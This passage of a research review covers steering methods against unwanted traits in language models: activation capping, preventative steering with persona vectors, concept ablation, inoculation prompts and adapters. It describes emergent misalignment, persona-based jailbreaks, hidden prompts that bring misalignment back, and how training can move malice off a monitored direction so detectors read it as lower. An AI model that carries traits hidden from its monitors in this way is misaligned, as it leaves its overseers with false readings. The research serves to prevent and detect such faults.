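Capping treats harmless and harmful characters alike. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, so capping would pull both back by a similar amount. Some legitimate user messages also lower the projection, such as those asking for a particular writer's voice or confiding in the model about a personal problem.

Capping doesn't eliminate role-play entirely. Capped Qwen was still willing to act as the insider-trading broker, though it refused the user's requests or suggested legal alternatives. But none of the four benchmarks measures the quality of fiction or role-play, so Lu and colleagues' claim to have preserved capabilities doesn't cover either one.

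Limiting activations to keep a model near the Assistant might also suppress what it uses to tell stories. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes an antagonism between the Assistant and narrative. It used sparse autoencoders to identify latents that shift a model between the Assistant and role-play, and nearly all of them are almost inactive in ordinary Assistant replies.

Models restrict the characters they play even without capping. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models act out forty stories from books and scripts. The characters kept their personas, but the stories moved away from the originals because the models' default behaviour limited what the characters would do. Capping could limit them further. It would also worsen the problem described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, where models lose the roles users give them and may return to their default behaviour. A company that runs role-play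 games could lower the threshold, but persona-based jailbreaks closely resemble role-play, so the company would lose protection against the attacks it most needs to block.

The evidence on emotional support is more reassuring. Capping preserved EQ-Bench scores, and the capped replies in the case studies were still supportive. In 40 ten-turn conversations with simulated users in distress, Herbster and colleagues found that their selective methods kept replies compassionate and coherent throughout, while coherence declined under constant steering. But they were steering towards compassion, whereas a model held near its default Assistant persona might still become more formal with a distressed user. That change might not show up in a benchmark of emotional intelligence.

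### When the default Assistant behaves badly

Because the rule doesn't change activations above the threshold, it can't correct faults that a model shows while fully in its Assistant persona. In Kumar and colleagues' study of personal advice, for example, Olmo rarely challenged users who needed to be challenged, although nobody had asked it to play another character. If such replies are typical of the Assistant, capping would leave most of them unchanged.

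The effect of a cap is harder to predict when fine-tuning has made the model harmful. If the training mainly weakened the Assistant persona, a cap calibrated on the original model could help restore it. In Vetter and colleagues' work on Llama, adding back a latent for claims about the assistant's role nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice, which supports this possibility.

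By contrast, Nadaf's results suggest that a cap acting only along the Assistant direction might miss the main cause of emergent misalignment. The direction that carried this misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct overlapped substantially with the default Assistant direction (cosine similarity 0.565). But when Nadaf removed only the part at right angles to the Assistant direction, the fine-tuned model's misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to 0%. A shift along the Assistant direction was therefore not enough by itself to cause misalignment.

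A direction for the specific fault may work better than the Assistant Axis. Herbster and colleagues took their honesty direction from the original Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to a copy that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial data. Fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 56% to 46%. Their two selective methods raised it to 79% and 75%. Lu and colleagues tested capping only on models as their developers had released them, so it is unclear whether capping along the Assistant Axis could produce a similar recovery.

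## Why would adding an unwanted trait during training prevent the model from learning it?

Subtraction and capping have to run with every response. Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced along with persona vectors, avoids this by adding the unwanted trait's vector during training and removing it afterwards. Because of how training determines what to change in a model, adding the vector usually prevents the model from learning the trait, even though it might seem likely to teach it.

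### The procedure

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 4,681 examples of malicious advice. In one of them, a user asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting the person and isolating them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Extract an "evil" persona vector from the original model with the contrast method.
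2. Run the model on a training example while adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at every token. Measure how badly the model predicts the example's text. This error is called the loss.
3. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss, keeping the vector fixed. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the rest of the data.
4. Remove the vector and use the model with its new weights.

The original model gives the gaslighting answer a very low probability. Training can raise that probability by shifting the model's activations towards malice, and this shift can also affect answers to other kinds of questions. With preventative steering, the vector supplies some or all of the shift during training, and that part disappears when the developer removes the vector.

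### A model with a single weight

The argument is easier to check in a model with only one weight. Suppose the training data demand a trait level of 1. The weight supplies w, which starts at 0, and the added vector supplies a. Training tries to minimise the loss:

L = (w + a − 1)²

Training lowers the loss by moving w against the slope, 2(w + a − 1). Suppose each step moves w by a quarter of the slope. With a = 0, the slope starts at −2, so w rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. With a = 1, the slope is zero from the start, so w stays at 0.

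In general, training ends at w = 1 − a. The developer then removes the vector, so w is also the trait level that users see.

| Supplied by the vector (a) | Direction in which training pushes w | Trait level after the vector is removed (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up | 1 |
| 0.5 | Up, half as strongly at first | 0.5 |
| 1 | Neither | 0 |
| 1.5 | Down | −0.5 |

In the last row, the vector adds more of the trait than the model needs to fit the training data. Training pushes w below zero to cancel the excess, so the model ends up with less of the trait than it had before training.

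The final value of w doesn't depend on its starting value. A model that already had the trait, with w = 1, would also end at −0.5 if trained with a = 1.5. The method should therefore be able to remove a trait as well as prevent one.

But in this model, preventative steering works no better than subtraction during use. If ordinary training takes w to 1, subtracting 1 from every response also leaves a trait level of 0. Any advantage has to come from something the model leaves out, such as the useful things that a network learns from the same data.

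### Does a real network behave like this?

The argument applies only if the vector supplies roughly the shift that the data would otherwise teach. Grant and colleagues' results mostly support this for malice. After ordinary training, Qwen scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil. Adding the evil vector during training, after layer 20 of 28, reduced the score to 33.3 with a coefficient of 2 and to 2.8 with a coefficient of 9.

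The protection depends on the vector's direction. A random vector of the same length as the evil vector left 98% of the undefended score, and a sycophancy vector scaled to that length left 95%. This counts against another possible explanation, that the model learns to misbehave only when something unusual is present in its activations. If that fully explained the effect, any vector would have worked. Context still plays some part. Under a different system prompt from the one in training, the steered model's score at a coefficient of 2 fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points.

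The weights must also be able to learn the kind of shift that a vector supplies, or w and a wouldn't be interchangeable. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) provides indirect evidence that they can. When a model trains on text written by a steered model, the direction it learns comes to resemble the steering vector. The similarity score passed 0.5 within the first 1,000 training steps for every trait. It was lower but still above 0.3 when training could change all the weights instead of a small added set.

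A large enough coefficient should also reverse the push from the data. Grant and colleagues calculated the direction in which training would move the activations at layer 20, and took its cosine similarity with the evil vector. Without steering it was 0.0122, a push towards evil, and with a coefficient of 2 it was −0.0214, a push away. Both values are small because most of what training changes at any token has nothing to do with evil. The push away then faded during training, and the activations settled further from evil than in the original model. The one-weight model predicts all of this when the coefficient is larger than needed to fit the data.

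The results also matched its prediction about existing traits. The researchers first trained Qwen to an evil score of 91.7, then trained it again on the same data with the vector added. Compared with the same retraining without the vector, the final score was 61 points lower at a coefficient of 2 and 88 points lower at 9. The final score depended on the coefficient and hardly at all on the starting score, since at every coefficient tried on both this model and the original, the two reductions were within 3 points of each other.

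If the vector supplies exactly what the one-weight model needs to fit the data, the loss is at its lowest and the model learns nothing. The analogy fails here for Qwen. Its loss was lowest at a coefficient of 0.75, but training at a coefficient of 1 still produced an evil score of 63.3. At the higher coefficients that gave good protection, the vector made the model worse at predicting the training data.

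Another experiment by Grant and colleagues suggests why. Without steering, they removed the part of the training signal that lay along the evil vector. The model still scored 89.6 for evil after one pass through the data, compared with 90.0 when the signal was left intact. When they instead forced that part of the signal to point away from evil, the score was 0.5. The model can therefore learn malice by other routes, so removing the signal along this vector isn't enough. Good protection seems to require a steering coefficient large enough to make the training signal point away from evil.

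This explains only part of the effect. When the researchers removed the same part of the signal during preventative steering, the evil score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, so about two-thirds of the protection remained without any push along the vector.

### What else the model fails to learn

The large coefficient would matter less if the vector blocked only the trait. Grant and colleagues tested whether it did by putting all the malicious answers in capital letters, so that the training data contained a harmless style along with the malice. A selective method would still let the model learn to write in capitals.

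| Coefficient | Evil score | Share of letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

A coefficient of 2 blocked about two-thirds of the malice and kept more than half of the capitals. Higher coefficients blocked more of the malice but also most of the capitals. A developer who fine-tunes a model to teach it something useful could lose part of what they wanted it to learn in the same way. The test was harsh because malice and capitals always appeared together in the training data. In real datasets, wanted and unwanted traits usually overlap less.

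Chen and Arditi's experiment on learning new facts is closer to ordinary use. A true fact that a model has never seen resembles an invented one, because the model's earlier training gives it no reason to state either. Training on new facts might therefore teach the model only those facts, or it might also teach it a general tendency to make things up.

The experiment used 1,000 facts about events after the training cutoff of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each rephrased as 20 question-and-answer conversations. Before training, the model answered about 6% of the test questions correctly, since it could infer some of the facts from earlier events. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93%, but the model also made up more answers to other questions.

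Chen and Arditi then compared preventative steering with subtracting the hallucination vector during use. They applied both methods at all layers and looked for the coefficient that brought hallucination back to its original score of about 20 out of 100. Preventative steering needed a coefficient of 1.25 and left accuracy on the new facts at 79%, while subtraction needed 2.0 and reduced accuracy to 37%. Subtraction also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while preventative steering left them almost unchanged.

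The one-weight model couldn't show this advantage. Both methods reached the same hallucination score, so the gap in accuracy doesn't come from one method suppressing the trait more. A plausible reason is that subtraction disturbs a model whose weights weren't trained to adapt to it. Under preventative steering, training can still store the facts in the weights, and no steering is applied when the model is in use.

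Accuracy still fell by 14 percentage points, which means the model got wrong about one in seven of the facts it would otherwise have got right. Chen and Arditi call this a minor side effect, but it might not seem minor to a company that fine-tuned a model specifically to teach it those facts.

### Training on harmless data

A developer who does not know whether a dataset will teach an unwanted trait might add the vector as a precaution. In the one-weight model, a trait level of 0 fits harmless data best, so the loss is (w + a)² and training ends at w = −a, which leaves the trait below its starting level.

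Chen and Arditi saw this when they trained the same Qwen model on correct medical answers and, separately, on answers it had generated itself. The second dataset is the cleaner test because it doesn't push the model in any new direction. Without steering, neither dataset made the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts. With steering, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero. The evil score stayed near zero, and MMLU scores hardly changed.

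It is good for a model to invent fewer facts, and probably good for it to be a little less sycophantic. But the emotion experiments on Claude showed that steering against directions such as "loving" can make a model harsher as well as less sycophantic. MMLU wouldn't detect that kind of change, so Chen and Arditi's conclusion that the method is unlikely to harm performance on clean data holds only for the kind of performance MMLU measures.

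### An audit of refusals

Tang and colleagues looked for side effects on safety. They fine-tuned three models on data that strongly expressed either hallucination or sycophancy, while adding the matching persona vector at one layer with coefficients from 0 to 3. They tested the models on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and on the unsafe prompts from XSTest, which also contains safe ones.

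Fine-tuning without steering raised trait expression to between 89% and 100%. The table shows trait expression at a steering coefficient of 3, and the change in attack success on HarmBench (the share of harmful requests the model carried out) between coefficients of 0 and 3.

| Model | Hallucination remaining | Attack success after hallucination training | Sycophancy remaining | Attack success after sycophancy training |
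|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector reduced how often the models carried out harmful requests much more than it reduced how often they invented facts. Most of the drop in attack success came at coefficients up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96% in all three models. MMLU varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points as the coefficient increased, and the text stayed coherent, so the usual checks would not have revealed the drop.

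The training data caused much of the problem that steering reduced. Without steering, attack success on HarmBench was far higher after hallucination training than after sycophancy training (61% compared with 8% in Llama). Tang and colleagues suggest that learning to hallucinate made the models less likely to refuse, and that the vector mainly counteracted this. Researchers elicit hallucination by telling a model to answer confidently instead of admitting that it doesn't know, so the resulting vector may partly represent a readiness to answer anything, including requests the model should refuse.

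These tests can't show whether a fall in attack success means the models became safer or just less willing to answer. Tang and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so a model that had started refusing harmless requests would still have scored well. They also didn't report attack success for the models before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether steering restored the original level of refusal or went past it.

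Results were also less favourable on XSTest. After hallucination training, attack success on the two Qwen models fell close to zero on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, but the 7B model still complied with about 25–30% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, and the 14B model with 37–43%.

After sycophancy training, the benchmark results moved in different directions. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose, while compliance with the unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, which is an improvement, but XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these benchmarks could have concluded that steering made the model safer, less safe or neither.

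Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Chance is unlikely to explain falls of 39 to 85 points in three separate models. It could more easily explain Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9%, or why its attack success after hallucination training fell to 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 and then rose back to 22.0%.

### One layer or all of them?

Chen and Arditi brought hallucination back to its original level, while Tang and colleagues still measured 77% in the same Qwen model, even though they used a larger coefficient. But Tang and colleagues steered at only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all 28, so Chen and Arditi's steering was probably much stronger despite the smaller coefficient.

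Grant and colleagues' work offers some support for this explanation. Steering at one layer turned the training signal away from evil only at that layer and later ones, so earlier layers might still have learned part of the trait. Steering at all layers gave evil scores of 13.0 and 2.6, compared with 33.3 for one layer at a coefficient of 2. But the all-layer runs used different vectors, built from how evil instructions change the model's activations, so the improvement may not be due to the number of layers.

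The trait seems to matter at least as much. Steering at a single layer with a coefficient of 9 almost eliminated evil in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only reduced hallucination from 99.3 to 86.0. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, a coefficient of 3 left hallucination at 98.5, compared with 99.2 without steering. In that model, the training signal already pointed away from the hallucination vector before steering. The model must have been learning to hallucinate from the data in some other way, so there was nothing for the vector to replace.

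Developers can measure this signal before training, and Grant and colleagues recommend this as a low-compute way to spot a vector that won't work. The check isn't reliable enough to replace testing the finished model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hallucination vector reversed the signal as it should but gave little protection.

The datasets also differ. Chen and Arditi trained on true facts, which encourage hallucination only indirectly, while Tang and colleagues used data selected to exhibit it. A weaker training effect should be easier to offset. Comparing steering at one layer with steering at all layers on the same data, with the total strength matched, would distinguish between these explanations.

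### Can the vector still be used for monitoring?

Persona vectors can also be used to detect unwanted traits. A developer can project a model's activations onto the evil vector and investigate if the reading rises. Some researchers would therefore rather not use these vectors in training, so that they remain an independent test of the finished model. If training used the evil vector, a low reading on it may no longer be good evidence that the model lacks the trait.

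The concern is strongest when developers train directly against a detector by adding its reading to the loss:

L = prediction error + λ × projection on the evil vector

Here λ sets how heavily a high reading is penalized. This loss rewards any change that lowers the reading, including one that moves the malice to a direction the detector doesn't cover. Preventative steering adds no such term to the loss. The vector is constant and the loss measures only how well the model predicts the text, so a lower reading does not in itself reduce the loss. With a = 1 in the one-weight model, w stays at 0 and the detector correctly shows no change.

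That reply answers the objection that preventative steering rewards concealment, but it doesn't show that the readings stay accurate. Grant and colleagues' measurements give a reason to doubt that they do. After training at a coefficient of 2, with the vector removed, the model's average projection on the evil vector was 7.0 units lower than the original model's, so a detector calibrated on the original would have rated it as less evil. Yet the retrained model scored about 33 for evil, while the original scored 0, and 30% of the retrained model's responses scored at least 50.

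A second weight shows how this can happen without any reward for hiding. Suppose malice has one part along the monitored direction, w, and another part elsewhere, u, and the data demand a level of 1 for each:

L = (w + a − 1)² + (u − 1)²

With a = 1.5, training ends at w = −0.5 and u = 1. The reading ends below its starting level, but the total, 0.5, is above it. The vector offset only one part of the trait, so the model still learned the other part in full.

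The damage may be repairable. The researchers took these readings while the models processed the training examples, not while they wrote their own answers. If steering mainly lowers all the readings by a similar amount, evil answers could still have higher readings than harmless ones, and a developer could set a new threshold on the retrained model. Until someone has checked this, a developer who uses a vector for preventative steering should judge the result by the model's behaviour, or by a detector built independently of that vector.

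## How does preventative steering compare with other ways of intervening during training?

If preventative steering works by supplying a trait so that the weights don't have to, other ways of supplying the trait during training should work too. Inoculation prompts and a newer method, inoculation adapters, test this prediction. Concept ablation fine-tuning is harder to explain this way because it removes the unwanted direction instead of adding it.

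### Deleting the direction

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model normally on the task data, and compare its activations on the same text before and after.
2. Find the main directions of change, using either principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder.
3. Read the texts in which each direction is most active, and pick out the directions that represent something unwanted. A person or another language model can do this.
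4. Fine-tune the original model on the same data while deleting the chosen directions with h ← h − QQᵀh. Stop deleting them once training ends.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that this cut emergent misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32B coding version of Qwen2.5 and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct.

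The one-weight model from the previous section suggests how adding a direction and deleting it can both prevent the same trait. With preventative steering at a = 1, the trait level already matches the training data, so the loss is 0 and training leaves w unchanged. Deletion sets the trait level to 0 whatever the value of w, so the loss stays at 1. Because changing w doesn't affect the loss, the slope of the loss is zero and w again stays where it started.

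But deletion also moves the activations, and zero may not be neutral. Suppose ordinary text has a projection of −2 on a malice direction and malicious text has one of 1. Deleting the direction moves ordinary text up to 0, most of the way towards malice, which amounts to preventative steering. If ordinary text were at 2 and malicious text higher still, deletion would move ordinary text away from malice.

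Casademunt and colleagues later separated these two effects. In one variant, they deleted the chosen directions from the activations but let the training signal through, as if they had subtracted a fixed vector. This worked nearly as well as the full method in one of their two models and not at all in the other. In that second model, they then left the activations alone and deleted only the part of the training signal along those directions, which recovered most of the benefit. They don't know why a different effect dominated in each model.

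When Grant and colleagues blocked the training signal, their model still became almost as malicious as it would have without the block. A likely reason is that they used a persona vector extracted with prompts, whereas Casademunt and colleagues used directions that fine-tuning had already been seen to change. Blocking a direction helps only if training would otherwise have changed the model along that direction.

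Drake and Eberstadt's results fit this explanation. They computed a single direction from the misaligned and aligned answers of models that had already become misaligned, then deleted it while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they deleted a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code nearly as often (8.0% against 10.4%). The size of the benefit is uncertain because this was one training run and the rates were low throughout.

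When they instead subtracted a 7B model's misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate rose from 24% to 50%, averaged over three runs. Subtracting random vectors of the same length gave rates between 15% and 20%. The one-weight model predicts the increase. With a = −1, training ends at w = 2 because the weight has to make up for what the vector takes away.

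Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a direction helps when the harm in the training data is hidden, as in insecure code, and can backfire when it is obvious. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they deleted the direction in the code experiment but subtracted a fixed amount of it in the medical one. Training can compensate for a subtraction by pushing harder along the same direction, but not for a deletion.

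### Asking for the trait in the prompt

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, and the model learned both habits. When the researchers instead added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

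The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and even harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the same method at about the same time, in a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*. They used it to try to stop models from writing code that passes only the visible tests, relying on false patterns in restaurant reviews, agreeing with wrong answers, and giving abusive replies on Reddit.

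Both groups explain the method much as Chen and colleagues explain preventative steering. A model that has been told to be malicious finds malicious answers less surprising, so training has less to change. This makes three predictions that they could check:

- *A prompt that brings out the trait more strongly should protect better.* Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four of five cases.
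- *A prompt that doesn't describe the trait shouldn't protect.* Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a working prompt but left out the flaw in the code, and it had no protective effect.
- *Teaching a model what a prompt means should turn it into a working prompt.* Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write in capitals when told "You are Alice". Prompts that relied on such a learned association worked as inoculation after that training but not before.

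This account doesn't easily explain the fifth case, in which none of the prompts made the base model Qwen 2 7B cheat on coding problems before training, yet using them during training still reduced cheating. Wichers and colleagues suspect that the model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. That would explain why the prompts didn't elicit cheating before training, but not why they reduced it when used during training. The method can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective against sycophancy.

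Drake and Eberstadt examined the activations of Qwen2.5-32B when it was fine-tuned on insecure code with a prompt that presented the code as a legitimate exercise the user had asked for. The prompt reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 0%, and fine-tuning no longer moved the activations noticeably along the misalignment direction. A prompt can therefore prevent much the same internal shift that a steering vector is meant to prevent. It also reduced insecure code from about 28% to 10% of coherent code, probably because it asked for insecure code and not for malice in general.

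### Supplying the trait with an adapter

A prompt can elicit only behaviour that the model is able and willing to produce. Riché and colleagues therefore replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and remove. They train this inoculation adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait, then keep it attached and fixed while they train a second adapter on the real task. Only the second adapter stays in the finished model.

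Two other versions use learned gates to set how strongly the inoculation adapter acts at each token. In the complementary version, the gate turns down the task adapter wherever it turns up the inoculation adapter.

To compare their adapters with earlier methods, they used nine tasks whose training data contained both a trait to keep and a trait to block:

| Model | Trait to keep | Trait to block |
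|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical vocabulary | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Writing in capitals |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3 32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
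| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a letter-shifting cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Writing in capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B (base) | Writing in capitals | Sycophancy |

This test is demanding because both traits must carry over to new questions. A method that stops a model from learning would block the bad trait but also lose the good one.

On average across the nine tasks, the plain inoculation adapter blocked the unwanted trait most strongly, but it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. The gated adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and blocked more of the unwanted one. The complementary adapter and inoculation prompting both kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning. The complementary adapter blocked the unwanted trait about as well as preventative steering, while inoculation prompting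 blocked it less. Concept ablation had a worse trade-off than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. KL regularisation, which penalises a model for departing from its original behaviour on neutral text, did worst overall.

The confidence intervals are wide and the ranking changed from task to task, so the average does not reliably predict the result on any single task. For example, in the French task with extreme-sports advice, the plain and gated adapters blocked more misalignment than prompting while keeping a similar amount of French.

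Riché and colleagues, who invented the adapters, ran the comparison, although they gave the older methods some advantages. In the four misalignment tasks, they reported the best of three prompts and the best of three steering vectors, but trained only one plain adapter per task. However, they applied preventative steering at a single layer, which may be weaker than steering at all of them. The original version of concept ablation takes its directions from ordinary fine-tuning on the task, but they took them from the inoculation adapter's effect on activations, which they argue isolates the unwanted trait better. If concept ablation depends on blocking the route that training would take, directions from a different dataset may miss that route, and the original version might have done better.

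In the last three tasks in the table, no prompt could reliably bring out the unwanted trait. Qwen refused to write hate speech, Llama couldn't write the cipher on request, and the Gemma base model followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods on these tasks, as the shared explanation predicts. Preventative steering worked against hate speech and the cipher but not against sycophancy in Gemma, where only the three kinds of adapter had any effect.

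### When the trait comes back

A model may also behave well once an inoculation prompt is removed because it has learned to misbehave only when something like that prompt is present.

Both explanations can be true at once. Suppose one weight, w, always acts, another, c, acts only when the prompt is present, and the prompt itself brings out a trait level of a:

L = (w + c + a − 1)²

If the prompt itself supplies 0.4 of the trait (a = 0.4), the two weights have to supply the other 0.6. Training increases them equally, so each ends at 0.3. Without the prompt, only one weight is active and the trait level is 0.3, well below the 1 that ordinary fine-tuning would give. With the prompt, both are active and the level is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1. Prompting during training reduced what the model learned overall, but it also made part of the trait depend on the prompt.

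Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found such cues in GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Harmless instructions, even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", could bring misalignment back, at rates of up to 31% depending on the instruction. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

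In a more extreme case, GPT-4.1 was trained on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when questions used the same format as those answers. Inoculating with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this when the model had no system prompt, but repeating the instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could also trigger the persona. Results varied widely between training runs, and far fewer prompts triggered the persona when a different inoculation prompt was used.

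Other common remedies also leave some misalignment that standard questions miss. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and ordinary helpful answers the rest, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when asked to format its answers as Python strings. Training on 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure code worked much better, with a rate of 0.41% under the same instruction.

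Riché and colleagues searched for these hidden triggers in three of their nine tasks, using system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, borrowed its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. All four kinds brought back the unwanted trait after inoculation prompting. The plain adapter created no new triggers. The gated one created a few weak ones in one task, and the complementary one created clear ones in two, though these were weaker than those left by prompting. Tests of preventative steering and concept ablation led to similar conclusions. An automated search using long conversations found no prompts that made the plain or gated models worse than the original, which is weak evidence that none exist.

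An adapter or a vector should leave fewer triggers because users can't recreate it by typing. If part of the trait depends on the adapter, removing the adapter removes that part too. But training data contain other cues that can still trigger the trait after preventative steering. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, the malice that remained after steering was much stronger under the training system prompt than under a different one. Users can also still ask for the trait directly. Riché and colleagues found that such requests worked after every method and, to a smaller extent, even after training on harmless data.

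Conditional learning can't explain all of the protection. If it did, any distinctive prompt would have helped, but Tan and colleagues' placebo prompt didn't. Riché and colleagues ran a similar control with adapters. A random adapter had no effect, while one trained on an unrelated trait somewhat weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait. It still blocked far less of the unwanted trait than an adapter trained on that trait, so supplying the unwanted trait itself matters.

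### Steering in reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments train models on fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, which changes inoculation's lasting effects. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers that it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. Repeating that prompt later produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Variants of the prompt no longer triggered misaligned answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 also improved substantially, but Qwen3-32B didn't.

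Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning and 6.3% when the reasoning was removed. Dubiński and colleagues think these two factors help explain the 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported from inoculation in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. But MacDiarmid and colleagues tested without the training prompt, so they wouldn't have detected misalignment that depends on it.

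Reinforcement learning can also use directions to teach a trait rather than prevent one. *VSPO* (vector-steered policy optimization; Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer each question at several steering strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each answer earns a reward for correctness plus a bonus proportional to its steering strength. Training then makes the unsteered model more likely to give the highest-scoring answers to each question.

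Unlike preventative steering, this method updates the model without the vector in place, so the weights have to learn what the vector was doing.

This method is useful when a model almost never shows the wanted behaviour by itself, because training then has nothing to reward. When users insisted on a wrong answer, Qwen3-4B was right only 23.6% of the time, and training with steered answers raised this to 64.2%. The method also made explanations more expert or more elementary, changed how confident answers sounded, and shortened them, while maintaining or improving accuracy. But the bonus depends on how strongly the vector was applied, not on whether the answer shows the trait, so training with a poor vector would reward the wrong behaviour. Zhang and colleagues name this dependence on the vector's quality as a key limitation.

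### Does the vector have to be the model's own representation of the trait?

Preventative steering seems to need less than that. Prompts and adapters can prevent a trait without anyone identifying a direction for it, so the intervention only has to bring out behaviour close enough to what the data would teach. Riché and colleagues found that adapters trained on unrelated subjects protected about as well as adapters trained on the same questions as the task.

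The cipher task is a clearer example. Llama couldn't write the cipher before training, so a vector extracted from its attempts can hardly have represented that skill, yet preventative steering still worked. The vector may have represented something cruder, such as a tendency to write garbled text, that supplied enough of the change the training data would otherwise have produced in the model.

Concept ablation depends more than preventative steering on finding the right directions, at least when it works by blocking the training signal, because training can still produce the behaviour through directions that were not ablated.

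The success of preventative steering is therefore weak evidence that a persona vector shows how a model represents a trait. A more direct test would compare several vectors for the same trait, such as the EPFL group's three "evil" vectors, which point in quite different directions. If each prevented malice equally well in otherwise identical training runs, the protection would depend on what a vector makes the model do and very little on its direction.

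## Are traits directions that can be scaled and added?

Preventative steering can apparently work with a vector that isn't the model's own representation of a trait. But the usual account, based on the linear representation hypothesis, is that persona vectors are such representations and that developers can scale and add them. Several studies from 2026 provide evidence on whether this account is correct.

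### What the hypothesis claims

In its general form, the hypothesis says that a model represents a concept, or "feature", as a direction in activation space. In 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic spelled out two more specific claims, which Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes and then tests:

- *Composition as addition.* The model represents the presence of a feature by adding its direction, so the activation for a text with several features contains the sum of their directions.
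- *Intensity as scaling.* The length of what the model adds represents how strong the feature is, or how confident the model is that it is present. If a passage probably refers to Monday but leaves some doubt, the model adds less of the Monday direction.

For a reply that is quite flattering and slightly humorous, the two claims together might give:

h = 3·d(flattery) + 1·d(humour) + everything else

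If traits are directions that can be scaled and added, raising the multiplier on a flattery direction from 3 to 6 should produce more flattery, not some other behaviour. Adding a formality direction should make the reply formal without making it less flattering.

Under the strong version of the hypothesis, all features work this way, while under the weak version at least some do. A single exception refutes the strong version but is compatible with the weak one. For example, Engels and colleagues found that models represent the days of the week as a ring, with each day identified by its position on the circle rather than its distance along a line. Persona-space interventions need only the weak version, but the trait being steered must be one of the linear features, and a developer can't assume that sycophancy is linear just because some other features are.

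The evidence for the hypothesis comes mainly from probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier that often projects an activation onto a direction and checks whether the result exceeds a cutoff. Probes work well for many concepts, including emotions in base models. Steering by addition also often has graded effects. For example, when Kumar and colleagues added a pushback direction, the model produced more challenges at each higher strength.

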